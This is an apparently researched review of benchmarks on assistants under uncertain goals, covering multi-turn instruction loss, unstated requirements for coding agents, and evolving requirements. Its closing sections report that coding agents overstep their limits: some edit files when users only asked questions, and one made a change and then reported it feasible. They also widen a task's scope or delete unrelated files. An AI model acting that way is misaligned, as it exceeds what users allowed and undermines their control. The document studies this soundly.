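Earlier tests of assistants that act while unsure of the goal mostly had about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ in *AssistanceZero*. Their assistant helps a person build a house in Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. Only the person can see the plan of the house. The assistant gains a point for each correct change and loses one for each wrong change, so if only the next point mattered, placing a block would be worthwhile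 whenever it was more than 50% likely to be right.

A standard reinforcement learning method barely helped. Most of its early guesses were wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. AssistanceZero learns to predict the goal separately from choosing actions. Its neural network estimates which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses these estimates to compare possible actions. With a simulated builder, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 179.

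Sixteen people then built a house under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant that imitated a human helper, and with an expert human. On average, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitator 1.7 and the expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

Participants were impressed by how the system learned from corrections. When they broke one or two wrong blocks, it broke others like them. In one case it had built the walls too high, and it lowered them after the person removed a single block. It acted as though that removal was the first of several corrections and made the others itself. This is a reasonable gamble when blocks are easy to replace, but someone who wanted just one gap at the top of the wall would have had to rebuild the rest.

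The assistant can also do some jobs while knowing little about the goal. After watching a person outline the foundation, it could dig the foundation out, which is useful for almost any house, but the final decorations depend on exactly what the person wants.

The study is less informative about when an assistant should ask or wait for safety. The assistant could move, build or do nothing, but could not ask questions, and the person could undo every mistake. Participants could also see the finished design, so they did not need to discover what they wanted partway through.

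Laidlaw and colleagues also trained assistants with eight different models of the person. One approximated the noisily rational model, and another planned for the highest reward. These two predicted people's actions poorly and produced the worst assistants. Building alone, they completed about 80% of the house in three minutes, compared with 25% for real people. The best assistants came from models that combined planning with imitation of recorded human play. The recordings covered only 18 sessions with five people, so a modest amount of real behaviour was enough to improve on the formula that most correction methods use.

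Theoretical guarantees need strong assumptions about the person as well. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a person and an assistant who work together repeatedly, where the assistant sees only the person's actions. Their algorithms eventually achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the payoff of the best joint strategy, and guaranteeing a larger share is provably computationally intractable. The bound on the average shortfall shrinks with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. The guarantee also requires the person to follow one of the algorithms, which an ordinary user is unlikely to do.

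## Testing language models on instructions that arrive in parts

People who ask a language model for help often know everything they want but mention only some of it at first, then add the rest over the next few messages. If the model answers the first message as though it were the whole request, its answer stays in the conversation while the missing details arrive.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave models the same tasks either in one message or spread over several. Every model they tested did worse when the details came gradually.

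### Splitting an instruction into pieces

One of their tasks is a school maths problem. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. How long will it take him to have 60? He loses 8 an hour to melting and so gains 12, which means he needs 5 hours. The researchers split the problem into five pieces:

1. How long will it be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is with his sister.
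3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

A model that answers after the fourth piece will probably say 3 hours, which is correct given the information so far, but the fifth piece changes the answer.

Laban and colleagues prepared 600 instructions this way. A language model proposed the pieces, and the researchers reviewed and edited them. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It has all the pieces and first states the overall goal, then reveals at most one piece per message, choosing whichever fits the conversation best. The model under test can answer, ask a question or decline, and it isn't told that more details are coming. The conversation ends when the tested model answers correctly or the user has nothing left to reveal, so a model often gets several attempts at a split instruction but only one at a complete instruction.

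Two controls give the model everything in a single message, either as the original instruction or as a list of all the pieces. If the splitting had lost information or made the wording confusing, models would have done badly on the list too. With the list, they kept 95.1% of their score on the original instruction, so most of the loss must come from spreading the pieces over several messages.

The researchers tested 15 models on six tasks: writing Python functions, querying databases, issuing commands to other software, solving maths problems, describing tables and summarising documents. They ran each instruction ten times, producing more than 200,000 conversations in total. They checked several hundred by hand and found that errors by the simulated user or the scoring tools had disadvantaged the tested model in fewer than 2% of them.

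### How much performance falls

Laban and colleagues give three figures for the loss that seem to disagree. The introduction gives a fall from 90% to 65%, which is 25 percentage points, or 28% of the starting score. The abstract gives an average drop of 39%, and a caption gives 35%.

The 39% is a relative loss. For each model and task, the researchers divided the score on split instructions by the score on complete ones, and these ratios averaged 61%. Every task counts equally, so one small model's drop from 7.6 points to 3.4 on summaries counted as a 55% loss. The paper doesn't explain the 35%, but it is probably a drop in percentage points. On the four tasks with right or wrong answers, the average score in the table of results falls 35 points, from 84 to 49. The introduction's 90% and 65% are higher than these averages and closer to the results of strong models such as GPT-4.1, which fell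 from 94 to 63 on the same tasks.

The researchers also split the loss into two parts, using the ten runs of each instruction:

aptitude = score at the 90th percentile of the runs

unreliability = score at the 90th percentile − score at the 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, leaving a gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs of the same instruction. Laban and colleagues conclude that models mainly lose consistency rather than ability.

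That conclusion depends partly on how Laban and colleagues define the two measures. On a task with a right or wrong answer, a model scores an aptitude of 100 if it succeeds in at least two of ten runs. If a model solved the snowball problem in all ten runs from the full text but in only two from the pieces, its aptitude would not fall, and the whole decline would count as unreliability. The two successes do show that the model can solve the problem from the pieces, so starting again is worthwhile. Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it and to take the result into a new conversation.

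A single follow-up message is enough to cause the problem. The researchers split each of 31 instructions into between two and eight pieces, and both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable even with two pieces. Scores did not fall on translation, where each message added two more sentences, because the model could translate the new sentences without redoing the old ones. The cup's height and tilt are more like those sentences, since the robot can fix one without changing the other. The snowballs' melting is harder to handle because it makes the earlier answer wrong.

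### Repeating what the user has said

If models lose track of earlier details, repeating those details should help. Laban and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on the four tasks with right or wrong answers. In one, the user repeated all the earlier pieces in every message. In the other, the conversation ran as before, and the user then restated everything in a final message.

| How the model got the details | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
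|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Earlier pieces repeated in every message | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Everything restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Repeating the pieces in every message recovered 31% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o. The paper gives a range of 15–20%, which fits only GPT-4o. Restating everything at the end recovered 44% and 52%, respectively, but to do this automatically, an assistant would have to detect when the user had finished.

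The comparison between the list and the final restatement is the most informative. The last message contains every detail in both cases, but the models scored 14 to 18 points lower when a conversation came before it. Forgetting cannot easily explain this difference, so something in the earlier conversation, most likely the model's own wrong answers, was still affecting the result.

### Results from newer models

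All 15 models date from early 2025 or before. Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the loss in accuracy fell from 39% to 33%, and on Python tasks some models lost only 10% to 20%.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the six tasks on older and newer models. Splitting the instructions lowered the average score across the tasks by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 19.3 for GPT-4o. In Laban and colleagues' table, GPT-4o's average loss is 28 points. The later study scored only the final reply and used different settings, so its figures for new models are not comparable with the original figures for old ones. Within the later study, Luna lost about 30% fewer points than GPT-4o. Stronger models had come out by the end of 2026, and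 their losses may be smaller still.

The loss also depends on the task. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split 750 questions that require several facts across several messages and let ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, search a collection of documents after each message. Performance fell by 11.7% when the search used everything the user had said and by 16.3% when it used only the latest message. Some of this loss came from the search, because a conversational clue such as "it was made by that person" is a poor search query. In other cases the search found the right documents but the model failed to combine them. Repeating earlier clues almost removed the loss for some search methods, a much better result than Laban and colleagues obtained without documents.

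*ToolTurns* (2026) tests follow-up questions, each of which is a new request that builds on the last one rather than a missing part of the first. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on the second follow-up, but the judge could not see evidence from earlier requests, which may have lowered the later scores.

### The case for guessing early

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that guessing early is a reasonable response to training. Developers train models to be helpful, often in ways that penalise evasive replies, so a model given only part of a request fills in what a typical user would want and offers a provisional answer. Many real users would welcome a provisional answer, but a test that counts only correct final answers gives no credit for it.

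Liu, Zhu and colleagues argue that the trouble starts with the user's next message, because models often take a new piece of information as approval of what they have said so far. Suppose the model has answered 3 hours and the user writes only that 2 snowballs melt every 15 minutes. The user means that the answer is wrong. A model that took the message as approval might reply that Jay will have 36 snowballs after 3 hours, which is true but answers a different question. It would be treating the lack of an objection as consent, like a robot that assumes the tilt is fine because the person hasn't touched it.

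They express the argument as a formula:

P(correct answer given conversation) = sum over possible requests of [P(correct answer given request) × P(request given conversation)]

A model's score on split instructions depends on how well it works out what the task is and how well it does a task it has understood. GPT-5.2 solved 91% of complete instructions and 48.5% of split ones. If its ability to carry out a task stayed the same and a misunderstood request never led to a correct answer, it must have understood about 53% of the split requests (48.5/91).

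Liu, Zhu and colleagues conclude that larger models and better training alone cannot close the gap, because the user has left out information that no model can recover. This is true early in a conversation, but by the last message of these tests the user has supplied every detail, and the same models do well when given those details in a list.

They also cite a relative loss of about 60% for models of all sizes, and attribute it to a shared picture of the average user. But in Laban and colleagues' table, 60% is roughly the share of their score that models *kept*. That share ranged from 50.5% to 66.1%, so the models lost between about 34% and 50%. This range is fairly narrow given how much the models differed in ability, but the loss later shrank to 33%, so it does not look like a fixed penalty.

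Their remedy is a mediator, a second language model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request before the assistant sees it. To prepare the mediator, another model compares failed conversations with complete versions of the same instructions and writes a few general rules. Five examples from each task were enough for this. One rule is that a user who has not explicitly approved an answer is not satisfied with it.

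| Model | Complete instruction | Split | Split, with mediator | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

(The paper prints 92.7 for GPT-5.2 on complete instructions, but the four task scores average 91.1.)

These are large gains. A memory system that stored facts from the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini only from 53.6 to 56.5, which again suggests that forgetting is not the main problem. But the results don't establish that misread intentions are the main problem, because the assistant works from the rewritten request, so the mediator also hides the assistant's earlier wrong answers. In Laban and colleagues' runs, GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4 from a plain list of the pieces, about ten points more than with the mediator. Much of the mediator's benefit may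 therefore come from letting the assistant start over without its earlier answers.

### Removing the model's own replies

Li, Li and colleagues tested the effect of earlier replies directly. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged and had the model write its final reply again. If the old replies were the main cause of the loss, replacing them should have recovered most of it.

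Across 2,973 conversations, the replacement raised the average score by only 2.7 points, compared with an average loss of about 19 points from splitting the instructions. The average gain was small because large gains and losses partly cancelled out. On tasks with right or wrong answers, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but also 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Scores rose by 22.3 points on tasks that required commands to other software. They fell by 13.3 points on Python tasks, perhaps because the earlier drafts contained useful work. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse overall without its own replies.

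The researchers then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly, and had the model redo everything after it. In 63.7% of these conversations, replacing at least one of the replies improved the result. This figure overstates how often a single bad reply ruins a conversation, because each conversation had about six replies to try, and rerunning a model can change the outcome even if nothing else is different. Some of the improvements were therefore luck, but the replies do matter. In a control with 40 conversations from one model, Qwen3-14B, replacing a reply raised the score by an average of 8.5 points more than rerunning the conversation from the same place.

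Most individual replies made no difference, and the harmful ones were not consistently early or late, so an assistant cannot fix the problem by always forgetting its latest answer. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) gives an example of the harm. After a user had revised a price several times, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported an old value that was still in its earlier replies.

### Finding the message it misread

Once a user rejects an answer, an assistant could try to work out which message it misread. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, propose a method called Loci. It treats each message as a constraint that rules out some of the things the user might want. If the user wants something the assistant has already ruled out, at least one of the assistant's constraints must be wrong:

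chance that a constraint is wrong = total belief in the possibilities it ruled out

Suppose an assistant is looking for a flight. The user asked to leave no earlier than 6 p.m., but the assistant recorded "before 6 p.m." It also recorded, correctly, that the user wants a direct flight. The user has just rejected the only early direct flight. Four flights remain: two late direct ones, an early one with a stop and a late one with a stop. If the assistant expects each constraint to be right 90% of the time, a flight that breaks one constraint gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and a flight that breaks both gets 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The total is 0.28, so:

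chance that the time is wrong = (0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01) ÷ 0.28 ≈ 68%

chance that "direct" is wrong = (0.09 + 0.01) ÷ 0.28 ≈ 36%

The two chances add up to more than 100% because both constraints could be wrong. Loci then keeps a constraint that is probably right, checks a doubtful one with the user and deletes one that is very probably wrong.

Morosini and colleagues tested this on a guessing game in which a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, asked its own questions. With Loci, the assistant needed an average of 8.1 more exchanges after a wrong guess, compared with about 12 if it checked every suspect constraint with the user and about 42 if it discarded everything and started again. Starting again takes so many exchanges here because the assistant also loses what the user told it. Laban and colleagues, by contrast, advise users to carry that information into the new conversation. Loci was also much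 better than Llama at identifying which of Llama's interpretations were wrong.

The method needs a list of everything the user might want, which is reasonable for flights but not for an essay. It also assumes the user's goal stays the same. If someone changes their mind about leaving late, a rejected flight does not mean the assistant misread anything.

### Training models to hold back

Rewarding a model only for correct answers encourages it to guess. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) added a reward for abstaining. In some training conversations, the model received every piece of the problem and earned a point for the right answer. In others, the conversation stopped before all the pieces had arrived, and the model earned a point for saying that it could not answer yet. Training began with problems given whole, then split them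 into two pieces, and into more once the model was doing well enough.

With Qwen3-8B, the share of the single-message score that survived splitting rose from 62.6% to 75.1%. The model also recognised incomplete problems 73.4% of the time, up from 33.5%. The balance between the two rewards was critical, as a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, shows:

| Practice conversations that stopped early | Score kept after splitting | Incomplete problems recognised |
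|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| None | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

Abstaining is easier to learn than solving problems, so with too much practice at abstaining, the model did it even when it had everything it needed. The developer sets the balance between answering and abstaining by choosing how many training conversations to cut short. The best proportion may differ from how often real users leave something out.

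Saying "I can't answer yet" also doesn't tell the user what is missing. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five small models to ask for it, using examples instead of rewards. In the examples, the assistant first says that it needs more information, later requests a specific missing detail, and answers only when it has everything it needs. A judge model checked that each requested detail was missing and necessary.

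After this stage the models waited too often, so a second stage taught them to use the information once it had arrived. The same model reads the problem twice, first as a list in one message and then as a conversation containing its own earlier replies. Training makes the word probabilities of its final answer in the conversation match those from the list. This works because the model can already solve the problem from the list.

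On split maths problems, the five models recovered 75% to 100% of the performance they had lost. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 44.7 to 71.7. Training on the examples alone, which taught it to wait and ask, raised it to 55.6, about two fifths of the total gain. The rest came from learning to answer well after a conversation, which suggests that early guesses are only part of the problem. With a little extra training, the models also recovered most of their losses on database queries and commands to other software. Telling models without this training to wait until they had all the details hardly helped and sometimes made them worse.

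These results count against the claim that training cannot close the gap, at least for small models and users who eventually supply every detail. They are weaker evidence about the value of clarifying questions, because the simulated user reveals another piece with nearly every message whether or not the assistant asks. A model that just waits therefore learns almost as much as one that asks a good question. A real user who believes they have finished would reveal the missing detail only if asked.

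### What simulated users leave out

The simulated user knows the full request from the start, reveals it steadily, never gives up and never changes its mind. Laban and colleagues argue that real conversations are messier and that their figures probably underestimate the problem. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) studies users whose wishes change, so the model must separate "what was said from what remains in effect". Splitting a fixed instruction doesn't test this. Chen and colleagues tried a milder kind of change, in which the user gave some false values and corrected them later. Their trained Llama model did about as well as before.

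In another respect, the simulated user may make the task harder than it is in practice. When a model answers 3 hours, the simulated user just mentions the melting snowballs. A real person would quite likely say "no, that's wrong", which would remove the ambiguity that Liu, Zhu and colleagues blame for the loss. In the records of real chatbot use described earlier, people often pointed out errors or rephrased their requests. Without a comparison of real and simulated users on the same tasks, it is hard to say whether the published losses are too high or too low.

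The simulation also gives models an artificial clue about when to answer. The first message in a split conversation is always incomplete and the last always completes the request, so a model trained on such conversations could learn to rely on a message's position. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) addresses this with 1,661 points in conversations, each labelled by whether the user has said enough for the model to answer. In about a fifth of the conversations, the user says enough early on, which makes position a less useful clue.

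Even deciding when a model had enough information to answer was hard. Eight people checked the labels and found that the original lists of required details often included ones that only confirmed what anyone would assume. Under those labels, a model that rightly answered without waiting for such details would have counted as answering too early. Building an assistant also requires knowing how often real users stop before they have said enough, which can't be measured in a simulation because the designer sets that rate.

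## Testing coding agents on requirements not yet stated

An online shop's checkout keeps timing out, so its owner asks a coding agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The shop's logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the reply failed to arrive, so a plain retry would charge those customers twice. The owner doesn't mention this because they don't know it.

In the split-instruction tests, the simulated user knew every detail and eventually revealed it, so an assistant could wait. Here, neither waiting nor asking "anything else?" helps. The owner would agree that each order should produce one charge, but the agent has a reason to ask about it only if it has read the logs.

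Liu and colleagues, who annotated the 100 coding sessions described earlier, use this example to introduce TiGanEval, a benchmark that measures how well agents meet unstated requirements.

### One task, three conditions

TiGanEval has 40 software engineering tasks and 24 research tasks, such as running a machine learning experiment. Each task has five requirements, which the researchers fix before the agent starts. Another language model plays the project's owner, whose first instruction covers none of the five requirements in 39% of tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%. The agent can find the rest in the project's code and records or by running experiments. It can also question the owner, who answers "I do not know" to anything outside their understanding.

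Each agent attempts every task in three conditions:

- In the literal condition, it gets the incomplete instruction and a prompt to treat this as the whole specification.
- In the partial condition, it gets the same instruction and a prompt to treat the owner's messages as evidence, which may be incomplete or wrong about causes.
- In the full condition, it gets the second prompt and an instruction that states all five requirements.

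The score is the average share of requirements met at the first submission. The last column below, calculated from the published scores, shows how far inference took each agent from the literal score towards the full one:

share closed = (partial − literal) ÷ (full − literal)

| Model | Literal | Partial | Full | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 34.7 | 68.8 | 92.2 | 59% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 47.5 | 69.4 | 94.1 | 47% |
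| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 50.3 | 66.3 | 94.4 | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.9 | 48.8 | 88.8 | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.9 | 41.6 | 84.1 | 27% |

Across the eight frontier models that Liu and colleagues tested, treating the instruction as evidence raised the first score by 16 to 34 points. The models still met all five requirements in only 3% to 28% of tasks when given a partial instruction, compared with 61% to 83% when given the full one. The drop for each model was between 53 and 67 points.

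The loss is smaller in the scores, at 23 to 43 points, because success requires meeting all five requirements at once. An agent that meets each requirement 69% of the time, independently of the others, meets all five only 16% of the time (0.69⁵). Success rate is the right measure for the shop, where a single missed requirement can cause double charges, but the scores better reflect how much the agents had worked out.

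The literal condition is stricter than ordinary instruction-following because its prompt forbids the agent to infer requirements from the project's documentation or fix anything the owner hasn't mentioned. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna scored zero in this condition, failing even the requirement the owner had stated, because the details of that requirement were in a project file. The gain of 16 to 34 points therefore measures how much inference contributes. It doesn't show how much adding "treat this as evidence" to a normal prompt would help a user. Measuring that would require a fourth condition with the agent's usual instructions.

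Agents found unstated requirements more easily in software than in research. In the partial condition, the frontier models reached 56% to 81% of their full score on software tasks and 30% to 66% on research tasks. When an agent runs a program that breaks an unstated rule, it can often see the fault in the output. An experiment with the wrong control group runs without errors, so the agent has to notice the problem in the records.

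### Three reports for four missing requirements

When a submission fails, the owner sees one consequence, such as a customer charged twice, and describes it in the next message. The agent can submit up to four times. By the fourth submission, the frontier models had met every requirement in 23% to 63% of tasks, and none had reached its own result in the full condition.

Part of this shortfall comes from the test's design. An agent receives at most three reports before its last submission, each about one requirement, but in 89% of tasks the first instruction leaves out at least four requirements. An agent that fixed every reported fault would still fail these tasks unless it met at least one other omitted requirement unprompted.

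But the agents fixed only 45% of the reported requirements by the next submission and another 15% by the one after. They didn't fix the remaining 40% in either submission, although the same models met 84% of those requirements when the full instruction stated them. A report describes a single failure, so the agent has to work out the general rule from it.

In one task, the owner reports that a response ended without releasing its network connection. The program must close the connection exactly once, whether reading finishes, fails or stops halfway, and must never read from it afterwards. An agent can fix and test only the reported case, then conclude that it has finished. A robot makes the same mistake if it lowers the cup only at the point where the person pushed.

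Liu and colleagues call this the most common failure after feedback, but it was the main cause in only 11 of the 100 failed attempts they audited. In 25, the agent invented a rule and defended it against the one documented in the project. In 21, the agent made no effective change even though its own test run had printed the violation. Another 24 attempts, mostly by small models, collapsed, for example into endless repetition. Better reports would help with some of these failures, but an agent that ignores its own test output may well ignore a better report too.

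Two agents' results diverged on a task about checking server settings every night. GPT-5.6 Sol met two of the five requirements at its first submission. It removed the fault the owner reported, but a second symptom of the same broken rule appeared, and Sol then submitted unchanged work twice. Because the owner always reports the most important remaining fault, Sol never received reports of the less important ones. GPT-5.6 Luna met only one requirement at first. It then found the rule behind each of three reports, met one more requirement that no report had named, and finished with all five.

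Liu and colleagues also had agents plan first. While planning, an agent could read files, run experiments and ask the owner questions, but it could not edit anything until it had written a plan. This did not clearly raise the success rate of any of the three models tested. The scores of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell by 13.5 and 11.3 points. Luna's rose by 4.3 points, which is within the variation between its repeated runs. The agents often stopped exploring too early, then carried out a plan that covered only part of the task.

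That tests planning alone, since the owner never saw the plan. Users in the SWE-chat sessions often interrupted once the agent had finished a plan, so having someone read the plan might bring out a missing requirement before the agent builds anything.

### Requirements that arrive in stages

TiGanEval's requirements all exist from the start. Users also think of new ones while trying out what the agent has built. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, built 61 tasks of this kind, each with two to eight stages. In one, a user of the drawing program Excalidraw asks for a menu that adds connected shapes. The user later wants the connecting arrows to find a new route when someone drags a shape, and later still wants blur effects. Twelve models attempted every task in three ways:

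| How the agent got the requirements | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| All at the start, in one session | 40.3% |
| One stage at a time | 51.6% |
| One stage at a time, with up to two corrections per stage | 64.1% |

Agents did better when the requirements came gradually, which seems to contradict both TiGanEval and the conversation tests. The main difference from TiGanEval is that the user here eventually states everything. Agents working in stages also got a new session for each request, while those with the full specification got only one. The comparison therefore doesn't show that users should hold requirements back. An agent given the full specification and just as many sessions might do best of all.

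Corrections raised the completion rate, but of the 733 stages that failed at first and received feedback, only 15.4% passed all their checks within two corrections. When an agent repaired one requirement, another stated requirement was still unmet 20.9% of the time. Later work also broke 11.4% of the requirements that had been working. In three quarters of the final failures, the agent had not tested the software the way a user would use it, or had tested a stand-in. For example, one agent checked an internal function while the live service still ran the old code.

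*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to real use, with 109 tasks rebuilt from 11,260 recorded sessions. A simulated user has the original user's goals and speaks only when the work of the agent being tested calls for it. Four people who compared real and simulated conversations mistook the simulated one for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

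The researchers measure how much steering an agent needs as well as whether it succeeds:

user correction = explicit corrections + 0.2 × hints that something is wrong

Claude Opus 4.8 did best of the seven models, with 63% of runs successful and an average correction score of 1.38. MiniMax 2.7 did worst, with 40% and 2.17. The correlation between success rate and correction score was −0.92. Some of this correlation is automatic because unfinished work attracts corrections, so the correction score is most useful for comparing agents with similar success rates. Fewer than 1% of the recorded sessions became tasks, and the selection favoured clear goals and measurable results, so users who were still deciding what they wanted are mostly missing.

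The best agent may also depend on how a person works. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) replayed 89 real sessions with five models, and the top model changed with how users specified and developed their requirements. Sixteen users then replayed their own sessions, and 14 changed their ranking of the models.

In Feng and colleagues' tasks, a requirement stays in force once the user has stated it, but people also change their minds. *DYNAREV* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents that operate websites handle such changes, using 181 tasks. Suppose a user asks for a daytime flight from New York to Los Angeles. After seeing the search results, they may add that it must be nonstop, ask for an overnight flight instead, or accept an overnight flight only if the daytime ones cost over $150 more. The user only adds requirements in 76 of the tasks, replaces an earlier requirement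 outright in 62, and replaces one on a condition that the agent has to check in 43.

The five models met every requirement in 28% to 43% of tasks. Immediately after a revision, they adjusted their behaviour appropriately about two thirds of the time. Revisions are not the only reason for these low figures. The user makes each revision only when the agent reaches a set stage, such as finishing the search, so an agent that gets stuck earlier fails requirements it was never given. Tasks with replaced requirements were not consistently harder than those with added ones.

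Rewriting the instruction as one current request helped, provided the browser stayed where it was. Resetting the browser made results worse. A fresh start often helped in the conversation tests, but an agent that has already found the right page loses that progress if it starts again.

### Work nobody asked for

An agent that looks for missing requirements may infer requirements that the user doesn't have. TiGanEval cannot detect this error because, unlike ordinary projects, its tasks are designed to guarantee that every gap is real and that the project's evidence points to one correct behaviour.

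Feng and colleagues examined how predictable their 147 later requirements were. An annotator first read only what the user had said so far and listed likely next steps, then saw the actual requirement. Earlier requests strongly suggested the general direction of 42. They also settled the behaviour closely enough to make building it early low-risk for only 16. Another 85 depended on new information from the user or on a discovery that nobody could have made from the earlier requests. The researchers judged a premature guess to be high-risk for 40 of the 147, for example because it would lock in a file format that other software relies on.

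An agent could safely have anticipated about 11% of these requirements, compared with the 52% that annotators, with hindsight, judged inferable in the 100 real sessions. Feng and colleagues' sample may understate how many requirements an agent can anticipate, because some tasks join requests that have little in common, such as checking web server modules and then formatting durations. Coding agents drafted the labels and one researcher reviewed them all, so the exact counts are uncertain.

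*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tested whether coding agents do more than the user asks. The study cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had a language model continue as the user, asking only "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3 edited files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. For example, when the simulated user asked how feasible a change would be, DeepSeek made the change and then reported that it was feasible.

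A person who checked ten of these cases disagreed with the automatic judge on three. In those three, the agent had edited only comments or documents, which the judge's rules counted but the person did not. The rate of edits that changed a program's behaviour may therefore be only about half as high, though ten cases are too few to be sure. Some users may also have welcomed the edits, since "Why is this slow?" can be a polite request to make the program faster. An agent that explains the cause and offers to fix it responds well whether the user wants an explanation or a fix.

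Kimi K3 also had the second-highest partial score of the five models in the TiGanEval table, behind MiMo, and closed the largest share of the gap. A readiness to act beyond the request could help on one test and hurt on the other, but one model is far too little evidence of a trade-off.

In real use, overreach causes fewer problems than unfinished work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers 20,574 sessions and finds that the agent went beyond the request in about 10% of the episodes where agent and developer were at odds. In two thirds of those, the agent widened the task's scope. Developers took over the work in 13% of the overreach episodes, more often than for any other kind of problem, probably because undoing the changes is easier than explaining what to remove.

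### What the scores reward

Whether an agent should build something early depends on what a wrong guess costs. Let p be the chance that the user will want the extra work, s the effort it saves them if they do, and c the effort of finding and removing it if they don't. Building it is worthwhile when:

p > c ÷ (s + c)

If removing a wrong guess takes twice the effort that a correct guess saves, the agent should build only when p, the probability that the guess is correct, is above 67%. A benchmark that doesn't penalize unrequested work in effect sets c, the effort of removal, to zero, which makes any guess with some chance of being right worth making.

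Feng and colleagues' main score goes further and pays for correct guesses. For a task completed in full, each later stage earns 1 if it already works before the user asks for it and 0.5 if it works straight after the request. Every correction multiplies the stage's value by 0.4. The score is the geometric mean over the stages. In a three-stage task, an agent that does exactly what the user asks each time, without a mistake, gets:

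(1 × 0.5 × 0.5)^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

An agent that guessed both later requests scores 1. A wrong guess doesn't lower the score unless it breaks something the tests check. This scoring is reasonable if the aim is to reduce how many messages the user has to send, but most of the later requirements in these tasks needed information that the agent did not yet have.

Some tests do penalise overreach. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents harmless tasks and counts actions outside their scope, such as deleting unrelated files. *PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) adds 186 requirements to 100 coding tasks, based on who the user is, and reveals them in stages. Many of these requirements limit what the agent may do. For instance, an analyst may have no permission to change a database, and a first-time contributor may want the repair kept separate from other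 changes. The best-performing model, GPT-6 Astra, completed both the original work and the added requirements in 48% of tasks. Typical work is probably easier, because the researchers looked for tasks that another model could do without the additions but not with them.

| Test | What earns credit | What happens to unrequested work |
|---|---|---|
| TiGanEval, by Liu and colleagues | Meeting all five requirements | No separate penalty |
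| Evolving requirements, by Feng and colleagues | Requested behaviour, with more for early completion | Loses credit only if it breaks a check |
| SWE-Together, by Wu and colleagues | Requested behaviour, with corrections counted separately | Counts only if the simulated user objects |
| DynaRev, by Zhang and colleagues | Requirements in force after the revisions | Extra steps lower a separate efficiency score |
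| PersonaCodeBench, by Wang and colleagues | The original task and the user's added requirements | Fails if it breaks one of the user's limits |
| Question-only audits, by Lim and Neo | Leaving files alone after a question | Counts as overreach |
| Scope tests, by Qu and colleagues | Staying within the task | Counts as overreach |

SWE-Together can miss objectionable extra work by a new agent, because its simulated user follows the recorded user, who never saw that work and so never objected to it.

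### Telling evidence from guesswork

The three conditions in TiGanEval are a good basis for an evaluator's own tests. The full condition shows whether the agent can do the work. If it fails there, a failure with the partial instruction is only weak evidence that it can't infer unstated requirements. The project, the checks and the number of attempts should be the same in all three conditions. A run with the agent's normal prompt would also show what users get.

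These runs cannot distinguish an agent that reads the evidence from one that always adds more than the instruction asks for. To tell them apart, an evaluator can keep the instruction and change the project. In one TiGanEval task, the owner suggests splitting database text at every comma, although some quoted values contain commas. A second version of the project could use a format that forbids commas inside values, which would make the owner's method correct. An agent that uses the evidence should handle quotation marks in the first version and split at every comma in the second. An agent that handles quotation marks in both would pass the original test without using the evidence.

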